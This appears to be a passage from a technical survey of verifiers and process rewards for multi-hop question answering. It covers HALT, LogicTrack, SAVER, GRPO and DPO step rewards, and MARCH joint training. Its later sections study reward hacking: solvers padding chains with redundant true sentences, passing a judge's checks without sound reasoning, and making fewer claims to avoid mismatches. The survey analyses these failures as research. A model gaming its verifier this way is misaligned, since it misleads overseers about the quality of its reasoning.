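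Roh and Han tested this rule on 1,000 questions per benchmark, using solvers that write a follow-up question, search for the answer and repeat, up to eight times. They compared gold expected claims, taken from benchmark annotations that a real system wouldn't have, with expected claims generated by a language model that is given only the question.

| Benchmark | Searches saved, gold claims (3B solver) | Searches saved, generated claims (3B solver) | Exact match gained by searching longer, generated claims (7B solver) |
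|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 37% | 17% | 2.8 points |
| HotpotQA | 45% | 18% | 7.1 points |
| MuSiQue | 20% | 2% | 3.6 points |

The 3-billion-parameter solver used its whole search budget on 78% to 88% of questions, so stopping early could save a lot of searching. With generated claims, stopping early changed exact match by no more than 0.3 points and cut the average time per question on HotpotQA from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds. However, the total number of tokens rose because of the extra text the verifier processed.

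The 7-billion-parameter solver, by contrast, almost always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of questions it stopped too early, before HALT had found a match for every gold claim. Roh and Han made it continue on those questions. On the 511 HotpotQA questions that HALT flagged using gold claims, exact match rose from 16.2 to 32.3. Using the full budget on the same questions gave 31.1, so additional searches after the evidence was complete did not help.

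Further searching helped mainly when it found the missing evidence. Exact match rose by 26.2 points on the flagged HotpotQA questions for which HALT eventually matched every claim, and by 2.7 points on the other flagged questions. This result is a stronger reason to use the rule than the time it saves, because even the more capable of the two solvers was poor at detecting when it had enough evidence.

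HALT never stopped the search early when none of the generated claims named a correct page. When the solver searched all of Wikipedia instead of the supplied passages, HALT used gold claims and found complete evidence for only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, but exact match on those questions was 39.1, compared with 10.9 overall. A system could use whether HALT finds complete evidence to decide which answers to trust.

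### Rejecting the whole answer

EvidenceLoop runs its verifier only after a solver proposes an answer with a list of cited claims. If the verifier rejects the proposal, it explains what is wrong, and the solver can use its remaining actions to fill the gap. If the verifier accepts it, all searching ends. Three solvers work in parallel for up to three rounds, and each new round starts with a summary of what the previous one found. If no round produces an accepted answer, a last solver tries to answer from the collected evidence without searching again.

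This design needs far fewer checks than SAFE, but a solver can run many searches based on a wrong first hop before the verifier checks it. On 200 questions, the full system raised the share of correct answers from 20.5% to 28.5% with DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the base model, and from 19.0% to 23.5% with GLM-4.5-Air, a gain of only nine questions. Both comparisons measure the combined effect of the verifier, the evidence store and the parallel solvers, and removing the verifier alone had made little difference.

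EvidenceLoop's verifier rejects unsupported answers, but in a test with the original DeepSeek-R1 it did not make the system better at declining questions it couldn't answer. *Demystifying Deep Search* measured this with an F1 score that rewards refusing when, and only when, the evidence is insufficient. The base model scored 18.8 and EvidenceLoop scored 18.0.

### Going back when the logic fails

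LogicTrack requires the solver to write each step in three parts: the context the step relies on, an explanation that states any assumptions that would otherwise stay implicit, and a conclusion. For the second hop of the Mingus question, the context would be that Mingus was born in Nogales, Arizona. The explanation would be that people are from the state where they were born, and the conclusion would be that he is from Arizona.

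A language model, GPT-4o-mini, translates the three parts into formal logic. The theorem prover then adds the opposite of the conclusion to the context and explanation. If the result is a contradiction, the conclusion must follow. Hu and colleagues combine this test with a check on the premises:

score = λ × (premise check) + (1 − λ) × (logic check)

The weight λ sets the balance between the premise check and the logic check. The premise check is 1 if the context comes from the supplied text, the assumptions are acceptable and nothing conflicts, and 0 otherwise. The logic check is 1 for a valid step, 0 for a refuted or untranslatable one, and a value in between if the theorem prover can't decide. Each step must score at least 0.8, and the average for the chain must stay at or above 0.5. If a step fails, the solver discards it and everything after it, receives a short description of the failure,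 and continues from the last accepted step.

After two failed attempts, the system accepts the highest-scoring candidate so that the solver can finish. A completed chain can therefore contain a step that never passed the check.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. These included logic puzzles, science questions and tax law, but none of the three multi-hop benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points, while the share of problems with both a correct answer and a fully verified chain rose from 19% to 36%. Some of that larger increase comes from using the same kind of check to select the steps and to grade them afterwards.

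Either check alone produced most of the gain in accuracy. On the tax law questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 60.3% without checks, 71.0% with the premise check alone, and 73.2% with the logic check alone or with both. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 52.9% to 64.0% with the premise check alone, 62.5% with the logic check alone, and 63.6% with both. The logic check did far more than the premise check to make the steps valid. For GPT-4o-mini, 37% of steps failed verification with only the premise check, compared with 16% with only the logic check. A multi-hop system whose verifier checks premises against a text but has no theorem prover might therefore get much of the gain in accuracy but less of the gain in valid steps.

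The records of failed and repaired steps were also useful for training. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three solvers on about 6,000 chains, many of which contained a real mistake, a marker for going back, and the corrected continuation. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B reached 68.1% without live checking, compared with 56.8% when it used LogicTrack without the training. However, a smaller share of its steps passed verification.

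### Repairing the reasoning before acting

Yuan and colleagues designed SAVER for AI systems that use their own conclusions to choose actions and update a memory. One unsupported claim can influence many later decisions in these systems, so SAVER audits a complete reasoning chain before the system acts on it. The model writes four chains in different reasoning styles, and a selection method picks two with different structures. The same model then looks for six kinds of flaw, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and contradictions. For each flaw, it records the step where it occurs and a condition that a repair must meet.

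The repair is meant to change as little as possible. It looks for a chain *r* that minimizes

(number of unmet conditions) + λ × (difference between *r* and the original chain)

The model audits the repaired chain again, because fixing one flaw can expose another. It stops when it finds no more flaws or after ten rounds.

With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, SAVER flagged 9.1% of the steps in its final chains, compared with 27.4% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On MuSiQue the figures were 19.7% and 37.6%. SAVER also had higher exact match scores, at 43.7 against 38.3 on HotpotQA and 31.8 against 27.1 on MuSiQue.

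But the repairs don't explain the better answers. When Yuan and colleagues removed the repair stage, the share of flagged steps on HotpotQA rose from 9.1% to 37.6%, while exact match rose slightly, from 43.7 to 44.0. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the share of flagged steps rose from 13.8% to 39.8%, and exact match from 47.7 to 48.1.

Most of the flagged steps may have had no effect on the answer. If so, the repairs made the chains sounder without making the answers more accurate, which would still be worthwhile for a system that stores its conclusions. Or the model may have learned from its own audit how to reword a step until it passed, without giving it better support. The scores come from the same audit that guided the repairs, so they can't distinguish these explanations. To tell them apart, people or a separately trained verifier would have to grade the steps before and after repair.

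## Training the solver with a fixed verifier as its reward

SAFE corrects a solver's mistakes one question at a time, without updating the solver's weights. The same kind of verdict can also be used to train the solver. The solver answers training questions, the verifier scores its steps, and training adjusts the solver's weights to make well-supported steps more likely. The verifier's weights stay fixed. If this works, the solver makes fewer unsupported claims even when no verifier checks its answers, which avoids the extra model calls.

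### From step verdicts to a reward

Most experiments of this kind use a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The solver makes several attempts at the same question, called rollouts, and each rollout earns a reward. GRPO then compares the reward with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Limits on the size of each update keep the solver from changing too fast.

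When the reward depends only on the final answer, every word in a rollout gets the same credit, and the solver learns nothing from a group of rollouts whose answers are all wrong. If the solver gets a hard question right 5% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group will be wrong about 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

A process reward scores individual steps. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, split the reasoning chain into sentences and compare each one with the evidence using HHEM-2.1, a hallucination detector from the company Vectara. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the rollout is

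*R* = answer reward + average sentence score,

where the answer reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a solver writes three rollouts for the Mingus question, each with one sentence per hop. Rollout A is entirely correct. Rollout B gives Mingus's birthplace as Tucson instead of Nogales, but still reaches Arizona and the correct answer. In rollout C, the solver names Phoenix as the state's second largest city and gives a population from memory.

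| Rollout | Sentence scores | Answer reward | *R* | Advantage | Advantage if only answers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| B | 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| C | 1, 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.36 | −1.41 |

An answer-only reward gives A and B the same score. The process reward scores them differently, but B's advantage is still positive, so training would reinforce the false birthplace. Li and Ng therefore reverse the sign of a sentence's advantage when it conflicts with the verifier's verdict. The false birthplace in B now gets −0.34, and the two correct hops in C get +1.36. Oddly, those hops get more credit in the failed rollout than in the perfect one.

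A more serious weakness is that a claim the evidence neither supports nor contradicts scores 0, the same as filler such as "Wait", and keeps the rollout's advantage. In the question about Lauren Bacall's spouse, a solver that supplied the marriage from memory would still get credit for that step if the rollout scored above average.

Li and Ng trained three solvers of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HaluEval-QA, a test of telling correct answers from hallucinated ones, rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. The untrained model is an easy baseline, but the method also outperformed both answer-only GRPO on the same data and a version without the sign reversal. Li and Ng did not test the solvers on a multi-hop benchmark.

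### Restarting from the first bad step

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, use the same detector to compare a flagged step directly with an alternative. When the detector flags a sentence, the software cuts the rollout just before it, and the solver writes a new ending from there. The solver trains on both versions. Because they share the same beginning, any difference in reward must come from what follows the cut. For a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, the new ending earned the higher reward in 83% of restarts.

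The reward is also stricter. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. If it is right, each sentence gets 1 when the passages support it and −1 when they don't, minus penalties for repetition. An unsupported claim is therefore penalized as much as a contradicted one, which closes the gap in Li and Ng's reward. The disadvantage is that correct early hops in a failed rollout, like those in C, also get −1.

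Nie and colleagues trained three small solvers on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Each cell of the next table shows the percentage of HotpotQA answers that a judge model found faithful to the passages, followed by F1.

| Solver | Untrained | Answer-only GRPO | Li and Ng's method | Step rewards with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.6 / 49.2 | 82.3 / 43.8 | 71.0 / 58.8 | 82.6 / 67.0 |
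| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.6 / 63.2 | 83.0 / 67.2 | 83.2 / 64.0 | 84.6 / 69.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.4 / 72.8 | 83.4 / 74.0 | 90.8 / 75.3 | 91.9 / 76.5 |

The restarts matter a great deal. Without them, the 1.5-billion-parameter solver scored 70.4 and 58.4, about the same as with Li and Ng's method.

The choice of verifier also matters. When Nie and colleagues replaced HHEM-2.1 with Qwen3-8B, which is a poor verifier without fine-tuning, the solver, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 84.7 and 69.9. Both scores are lower than the untrained solver's, so training with a poor verifier can be worse than not training at all.

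### Learning from pairs of steps

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no reward during training. Its data consist of pairs of alternative continuations, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For each continuation, let

*u* = β log(probability under the solver being trained / probability under the original solver).

Training minimizes the loss −log σ(*u* of chosen − *u* of rejected), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the solver favors the chosen continuation over the rejected one more strongly than the original solver did. The constant β controls how far the solver can move from the original.

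In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) use a fixed verifier to find these pairs. They had the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B label the steps in 31,728 reasoning chains, then trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier to write a short rationale and a verdict of 1 or 0. The verdict covers both whether the step is logically sound and whether the retrieved text supports it.

The solver then builds a tree of possible chains for each practice question. From any point in a chain, it proposes several next steps, and a search algorithm explores the more promising branches. Each step gets the score

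*V* = average value of the branches below it + α × verdict,

where α sets the weight of the verdict. A finished branch takes its value from the F1 of its answer, and an unfinished one from the verifier. If two steps from the same point differ enough in *V*, they become a training pair. In the Mingus question, for example, the solver might reach Arizona and then name Tucson on one branch and Phoenix on another. Tucson would become the chosen step and Phoenix the rejected one.

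This produced 15,877 pairs from 5,000 questions for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which searched Wikipedia for evidence. The trained solver averaged 34.5 exact match on five benchmarks, compared with 32.0 for Search-R1, an earlier system trained with answer rewards on about 170,000 examples. When Kim and colleagues removed the verifier and chose pairs by answer F1 alone, the average was 32.7. The verifier added 1.8 points on average, but only 0.2 on MuSiQue (12.3 to 12.5). Kim and colleagues evaluated only the answers, so it's unclear how much the reasoning improved.

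The training method made a larger difference than the verifier. Imitating only the chosen steps gave an average of 30.2, and a method that labels steps as good or bad without pairing them gave 28.0.

Kim and colleagues also tried using the verifier's feedback to generate additional steps for the training pairs. This lowered exact match by 10.7 points, which they attribute to the added steps differing from the solver's own writing. Nie and colleagues' restarts avoid this problem because the solver continues from its own text without feedback.

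All of these methods need evidence to check the steps against. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, a 2026 paper on step-level training, criticizes them for relying on external knowledge. This dependence matters less for multi-hop benchmarks, which supply the evidence.

### What answer-only rewards do to the reasoning

The usual argument for process rewards is that rewarding only the answer makes the reasoning worse. *GRACE*, introduced earlier as a benchmark, tests this with three Qwen3 solvers. One version of each was trained with answer F1 as its only reward, and another also received step rewards from a Qwen3 verifier fine-tuned on the benchmark's labeled chains. The table shows step faithfulness, as judged by Qwen3.5-27B, then F1 on multi-hop questions.

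| Solver | Untrained | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7 / 17.7 | 63.6 / 39.1 | 74.6 / 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 / 49.1 | 77.7 / 53.8 | 78.7 / 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 / 53.2 | 76.1 / 60.2 | 79.1 / 63.5 |

Answer-only training greatly improved the smallest and largest solvers' answers but made both solvers less faithful. It did not reduce the middle solver's faithfulness. Adding step rewards improved both answers and faithfulness for all three. Scores from a second judge, Gemma-4-31B, showed the same pattern. However, the first judge, Qwen3.5-27B, also helped label the data that trained the verifier, so its scores may favor solvers trained with that verifier.

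Nie and colleagues found that on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, answer-only training made their 1.5-billion-parameter solver's answers more faithful but its reasoning chains less so. Full training with step rewards and restarts made the chains more faithful. Among chains with correct answers, the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%, according to a judge that had not supplied the rewards.

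But answer-only rewards don't always make a solver's reasoning less faithful. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. In one version, the solver wrote only its reasoning and an answer, and they rewarded it only for correct format and a correct answer. The share of faithful reasoning chains rose from 76.5% to 81.7% on MuSiQue and from 86.7% to 91.3% on 2WikiMultihopQA, and fell from 93.7% to 93.0% on HotpotQA. Solver size probably doesn't explain the difference from *GRACE*, where the 8-billion-parameter solver became less faithful.

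A reward for formatting can also make the solver's reasoning less faithful to the text it retrieves. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, compared Search-R1 with and without an added reward for correct formatting. Exact match scores were almost the same (43.4 with the format reward and 43.1 without it), but the share of reasoning passages that faithfully used the retrieved text was 36.3% with it and 60.8% without it. The version trained with the format reward often went straight to its next search without discussing what it had just found.

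Bad reasoning can lead to errors on related questions even when the original answer is right. Nie and colleagues collected correct NewsQA answers with unfaithful reasoning steps, then used GPT-5.2 to write new questions about the same articles that targeted the mistakes. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter solver gave faithful answers to 41% of the new questions. Answer-only training raised this to 53%, and the full method raised it to 66%. The researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions, which inflated the failure rates, but the comparison still suggests that training on steps fixed errors that training on answers alone did not.

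### Whether faithfulness costs accuracy

A reward for faithfulness could make a solver too cautious or distract it from finding the answer. The next table shows how scores changed when researchers added a verifier's reward to training. It omits Li and Ng, who show the equivalent comparison only as curves.

| Source | Verifier | Solver | Change in answer score | Change in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
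| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen2.5-7B | +1.8 exact match | +1.9 |
| *GRACE* | Fine-tuned Qwen3 | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | +1.0 to +3.3 F1 | +1.0 to +11.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | +1.6 exact match | +8.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | Fine-tuned 8B model | Qwen2.5-7B | +1.8 exact match | Not measured |
| Nie and colleagues (HotpotQA) | HHEM-2.1 | Three solvers, 0.6B to 1.7B | +2.1 to +23.2 F1 | +0.3 to +8.5 |

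Accuracy did not fall in any of these comparisons, and most of the gains are between one and three points. The 23-point gain is an outlier. Answer-only training had lowered that solver's F1 below its untrained score, so the baseline was unusually weak. The last row also includes the effects of the restarts and the repetition penalties.

Liu and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. In the full version of their system, CRAFT, the solver writes a plan, lists the passages it will cite, reasons from them and gives an answer. A program rewards the format, the choice of passages and the answer. A judge model then checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only the listed passages, whether those passages support its claims, and whether the answer follows. The solver's reward from the judge is the share of these four checks it passes.

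On MuSiQue, training without the judge raised exact match from 35.8 to 51.5 and faithfulness from 58.5 to 82.0. Training with the judge raised them to 53.1 and 83.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rewards that a program can calculate. The judge added small gains on all three benchmarks in all four versions of the format that include reasoning.

The results of Zhou and colleagues show how a stronger emphasis on faithfulness can reduce the gain in accuracy. They trained a reward model on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge whether a solver's reasoning makes proper use of the text it has just retrieved. The combined reward is

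*R* = 1.0 × exact match + 0.05 × use of retrieved text + 0.02 × answer found in the reasoning.

The best version left out the last term and trained on answers alone for one pass through the data before phasing in the faithfulness reward. The table compares this version with one that used the faithfulness reward from the start. All scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Exact match | Faithful use of retrieved text |
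|---|---|---|
| Answers only (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 60.8 |
| Faithfulness reward from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 |
| Faithfulness reward added later | 44.7 | 69.7 |

Zhou and colleagues call the second row reward hacking, earning a higher reward without doing the task better. They suggest that the early reward kept the solver from exploring different ways to reason. The solver still matched the baseline's accuracy, so the early reward prevented a gain but didn't cause a loss. The faithfulness scores come from the same reward model used in training, so we can't tell from them whether the extra seven points reflect better reasoning or just answers that better satisfy the model. Raising either faithfulness weight above 0.05 also hurt performance.

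This training may reduce performance outside question answering. When Li and Ng increased the number of multi-hop questions in the training mix to 8,000, accuracy on a mathematics test fell. However, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that reinforcement learning with an automatic factuality check cut the hallucination rate in long answers by 23.1 percentage points, without making the answers less detailed or less helpful.

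On this evidence, a modest reward for faithfulness doesn't reduce accuracy and probably improves it slightly. This may not hold for very small solvers. Liu and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter solver learned the required format but got almost every answer wrong before and after training.

### True steps that add nothing

A solver can raise its process reward without reasoning any better, most simply by writing more sentences that the verifier is sure to accept. In the Mingus example, rollout B has an average sentence score of 0.5 because one of its four claims is false. If the solver kept the false claim and added twelve restatements of facts from the passages, the average would rise to 0.875 and the total reward from 1.5 to 1.875, close to that of the perfect rollout.

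Nie and colleagues saw this happen during training. One question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The solver correctly identified the directors as Ringo Lam and Henri Colpi, then restated this for dozens of sentences, often adding that it "aligns" with the provided information. Its output included dates from 1921 for Colpi and 1955 for Lam but never compared them.

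They address this by penalizing redundant sentences. For each sentence that the verifier accepts, a small language model finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, the new sentence loses 0.2 for each time the solver has restated that earlier sentence, including this one. The first restatement earns 0.8 instead of 1, the second earns 0.6, and the fifth earns nothing. A separate penalty applies when a rollout repeats too many word sequences.

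Nie and colleagues first considered counting every similar earlier sentence, but this penalized long chains too heavily. Of the penalized chains longer than 500 tokens, 71% received a larger penalty under that rule.

The next table shows the effect of removing each penalty for the 1.5-billion-parameter solver, averaged over five datasets.

| Training | Faithful answers, % | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 79.8 | 62.3 |
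| Without the penalty for similar sentences | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| Without the penalty for repeated word sequences | 74.1 | 54.7 |

The penalty designed for this exploit helped a little, but much less than the cruder one. But on HotpotQA, the only multi-hop dataset of the five, removing the targeted penalty raised F1 from 67.0 to 67.4. These scores measure only the answers, so they don't show how many empty steps remained in the reasoning.

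A solver could also get around the penalty for similar sentences by restating its most recent paraphrase each time, so that the count for any earlier sentence never rises above one. It could also add facts that are true and new but irrelevant. The chain about *Wild City* includes many details of Lam's career, such as his first American film, that don't help answer the question. SAFE's verifier would reject such steps as irrelevant, which suggests that a process reward should check relevance as well as support. Solvers can also avoid checks by making fewer claims, which is also a problem when the solver and checker train together.

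### Other weaknesses of a fixed verifier

Training can reinforce any error that the verifier consistently misses. Liu and colleagues had people check whether the cited passages supported the claims in 500 MuSiQue chains from their trained 7-billion-parameter solver. The verifier agreed with the human checkers on 91.6% of the chains, but it accepted 25 (23%) of the 108 chains in which they found unsupported claims. It wrongly rejected about 4% of the remaining chains. The solver had already trained against this verifier, so some of the unsupported claims may have survived because the verifier couldn't detect them.

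The smallest CRAFT solver is a more extreme case. By the end of training, its chains passed 88% of the judge's individual checks, a higher rate than the solvers three and six times its size achieved. Yet when the same judge gave overall verdicts on test questions, it accepted fewer than 2% of the solver's chains. The two figures come from different questions and scoring rules, but with a gap this large, the solver had probably learned to satisfy the checks without reasoning properly.

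The same weakness can appear without any training, when a verifier only chooses among finished chains. Kim and colleagues sampled up to 128 chains per question and kept the one that a verifier scored highest. With two verifiers built for mathematics or general reasoning, F1 fell as the number of candidates grew, often below that of a simple majority vote. More candidates gave the verifiers more chances to choose a plausible chain that the evidence didn't support. Their own verifier, trained to check the retrieved text, did better, matching the majority vote on two datasets and beating it by 4.9 points on HotpotQA.

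## Training the solver and the checker together

A verifier with fixed weights can't learn to catch the errors it misses. Another option is to train it along with the solver. *MARCH*, by Li and colleagues at Alibaba, does this with a single model that plays every role. The training needs no reference answers because the reward depends only on whether the solver and the checker agree.

### One model in three roles

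MARCH gives the same weights a different prompt for each role: solver, decomposer (the paper calls it the Proposer) and checker. Recall that the decomposer asks only about critical numbers in the solver's response, and that the checker answers blind and by majority vote. The reward is

*R* = 0 if every number matches, and −1 otherwise.

Li and colleagues call this a zero-tolerance reward. Their reasoning is that a single hallucinated claim invalidates the whole chain.

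The solver's response and the checker's answers both receive *R*. The training method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a relative of GRPO. Instead of comparing several attempts at the same question, PPO trains a value model to predict the reward. The advantage *A* of each token measures how much better the outcome was than the prediction. For a batch of *N* questions, the weights move in the direction

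(1/2*N*) Σ [ Σₜ *A*(*s*ₜ) ∇log π(*s*ₜ) + Σₜ *A*(*c*ₜ) ∇log π(*c*ₜ) − β ∇KL ].

Here *s*ₜ and *c*ₜ are the tokens written by the solver and the checker, and π is the probability the model gives each token. The gradient ∇ is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. KL measures how far the model differs from its original version, and β sets the penalty for that difference. The decomposer's questions are not rewarded directly, but the decomposer still changes because it uses the same weights.

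The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on two datasets, one with 4,721 biomedical questions and the other with 9,000 multi-hop questions, half from 2WikiMultihopQA and half from MuSiQue. Training on the checker's answers as well as the solver's added only about 14 minutes to a run of several hours, since the checker has to answer the questions whether or not its answers are used for training.

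### One mismatch among five claims

One example in the paper is a question about a form of parkinsonism found on Guadeloupe. The solver's response lists seven features, and the decomposer turns it into five questions. The answers are 52 and 59 (the lowest and highest percentages of patients with hallucinations), 50 (dysautonomia), 89 (cortical myoclonus) and 78 (a sleep disorder). The checker finds the same five numbers, so the reward is 0.

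If the checker had answered 98 instead of 89, the reward would have dropped to −1, the same as if all five numbers had been wrong. Li and colleagues also tested a proportional reward, −(mismatches / claims), which would be −0.2 for one mismatch and −1 for five.

The checks in this example also left out four of the seven features, including the claims that patients don't respond to the drug levodopa and that the disease is associated with eating soursop. The two hallucination figures come from different passages about different groups of patients. The solver combined them into a range of 52–59%, and the decomposer asked only about the two ends of that range. The range may be a fair summary, but no question tested whether the figures should be combined, so the checker could not object.

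### Results on multi-hop questions

Li and colleagues tested 500 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. They sampled eight responses per question, had Qwen3-235B-A22B judge each one, and took the majority verdict. Each table cell gives average accuracy for the biomedical setting, then for the multi-hop setting.

| Starting model and prompt | Without MARCH | MARCH, solver only | MARCH, solver and checker |
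|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.3 / 19.3 | 29.2 / 31.6 | 35.7 / 37.8 |
| With RLHF | 44.7 / 48.7 | 48.3 / 51.7 | 49.6 / 53.6 |
| With RLHF and ten examples in the prompt | 48.5 / 48.4 | 49.7 / 49.1 | 61.3 / 54.4 |
| With RLHF and a step-by-step prompt | 50.9 / 51.0 | 52.3 / 54.2 | 59.1 / 57.8 |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) here means training with a general reward model that favors helpful and harmless responses. It does not specifically reward claims that the passages support, but RLHF alone still reached 44.7% or 48.7%, well above the 35.7% or 37.8% that MARCH reached alone.

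The plain model's 19.3% is therefore a poor baseline. Kwon and colleagues measured 66.6% for the same model without a verifier, although they used a different judge, a step-by-step format and fewer MuSiQue passages. Much of the improvement from 19.3% may come from learning to give a usable answer. The comparison with RLHF is more informative. MARCH scored about five points higher than RLHF with an ordinary prompt and seven to eight points higher with a step-by-step prompt.

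A stronger starting model also gained less. Qwen3-8B averaged 67.3% before training and about 72% after training on either dataset. MuSiQue accuracy rose from 48.0% to 53.2% or 53.6%, depending on the training dataset, and HotpotQA accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.2% or 86.0%.

With ten examples in the prompt, training on biomedical questions led to higher multi-hop accuracy than training on multi-hop questions. This may be because biomedical responses contain more numbers, and the checker examines only numbers. The result also suggests that MARCH teaches models to read passages carefully in general, rather than to join hops.

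### What training the checker adds

In the solver-only version, the checker still supplies the reward, but the update uses only the solver's responses. Adding the checker's answers to the update raised multi-hop accuracy in all eight comparisons in the table, by 1.3 to 11.6 points. The smallest gains, 1.3 and 1.9 points, were for the RLHF model with an ordinary prompt.

It's unclear whether better checking or additional practice produced these gains, because Li and colleagues report no test of the checker alone on labeled claims. The checker has to find a number in the passages and cite the evidence for it, which is good practice for answering questions. A model trained in both roles also trains on twice as many outputs per question.

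The benefit also depends heavily on the reward. The next table shows results for the plain Llama model. The grounding score is the average score on four tests of whether responses stick to the supplied text. The averages are calculated from the individual scores because some of the paper's averages don't match them.

| Training data | Reward | Outputs in the update | Grounding | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
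| Multi-hop | Proportional | Solver | 69.0 | 29.1 |
| Multi-hop | Proportional | Solver and checker | 75.8 | 28.3 |
| Multi-hop | All-or-nothing (−1 or 0) | Solver | 79.5 | 31.6 |
| Multi-hop | All-or-nothing (−1 or 0) | Solver and checker | 78.8 | 37.8 |
| Biomedical | All-or-nothing (0 or 1) | Solver | 66.1 | 27.1 |
| Biomedical | All-or-nothing (0 or 1) | Solver and checker | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| Biomedical | All-or-nothing (−1 or 0) | Solver | 72.4 | 29.2 |
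| Biomedical | All-or-nothing (−1 or 0) | Solver and checker | 76.6 | 35.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward of −1 or 0 gave the best results with both datasets. Training the checker improved multi-hop accuracy only with this reward, and lowered it by one to two points with the other two. Training the checker raised the grounding score in three of the four comparisons, but lowered it slightly, from 79.5 to 78.8, with the −1 or 0 reward on the multi-hop data.

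The difference in results between "−1 or 0" and "0 or 1" is especially puzzling. The two scales differ by a constant, so an accurate value model should produce nearly the same advantages from both. Li and colleagues suggest that successes are rare early in training, so a reward for success gives the model little to learn from. Another possible reason is that PPO discounted the final reward by a factor of 0.998 per token, so at the start of a 500-token response it counts for only 37% of its value. Longer responses therefore shrink both penalties and bonuses. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and some of the gap could be chance variation between training runs.

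### Grounding benchmarks

MARCH's largest gains are on benchmarks that test whether a response follows a supplied text.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | MARCH, biomedical data | MARCH, multi-hop data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth and FaithBench (average) | 55.2 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| Facts Grounding | 57.1 | 85.2 | 80.1 |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 29.7 | 52.3 | 51.6 |

RAGTruth and FaithBench cover summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions. Facts Grounding uses long documents from fields such as medicine and law, and GPT-4o, a much larger but now old model, scored 79.2 on it. In ContextualJudgeBench, the model chooses the better of two responses. Improvement on this benchmark is the best evidence that training also improved the model's judgment, although the task differs from checking a number blind.

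Some of the figures need correcting or explaining. The 80.1 on Facts Grounding matches the solver-only score in the ablations, where the jointly trained model scored 76.6. The untrained model's score for describing data is 48.7 in the main results but 28.7 in the ablations. These discrepancies don't rule out the gains, but they make differences of a few points hard to trust.

The choice of checkpoint also favors the trained models. Li and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the highest average across all the evaluation benchmarks. With 32 questions per step, the multi-hop dataset allows up to 14 saved versions. If all 14 were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring one would appear about 1.7 points better than it was. The untrained model has only one version, so it doesn't get this advantage.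 Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of questions would have avoided the problem.

### Shrinking claim counts

A solver can avoid mismatches by making fewer claims. Suppose each number has an independent 10% chance of a mismatch.

| Numbers in the response | Chance that all match | Average all-or-nothing reward | Average proportional reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | −0.41 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 73% | −0.27 | −0.10 |
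| 1 | 90% | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The all-or-nothing reward favors a shorter list of claims even when every claim is equally reliable, while the proportional reward favors dropping only the claims that are riskier than average.

Li and colleagues looked for this problem and found that, in training on the biomedical questions, the decomposer gradually produced fewer questions on average. The average fell further when they trained the checker as well. They attribute the fall to the decomposer leaving out risky claims. The solver may also have written fewer numbers, and we can't tell the two apart from a count of questions. This matters because errors stay in the response when the decomposer skips claims, but if the solver omits them, the response is less informative.

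Telling the decomposer to write at least a set number of questions, such as three, kept the count much more stable. But the instruction controls only the number of questions. A short response to the Mingus question might contain just two numbers, the year 1900 and the population of 7,531. The decomposer would then have to write an easy question, repeat one or invent one to reach three. A better safeguard would measure the share of the response's claims that the questions cover.

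In the extreme case, a response has no numbers to compare, so the condition "every number matches" holds automatically and the formula gives the maximum reward of 0. The paper doesn't mention a special rule for this, but any implementation should have one because many multi-hop answers are names.

### When the solver and checker share an error

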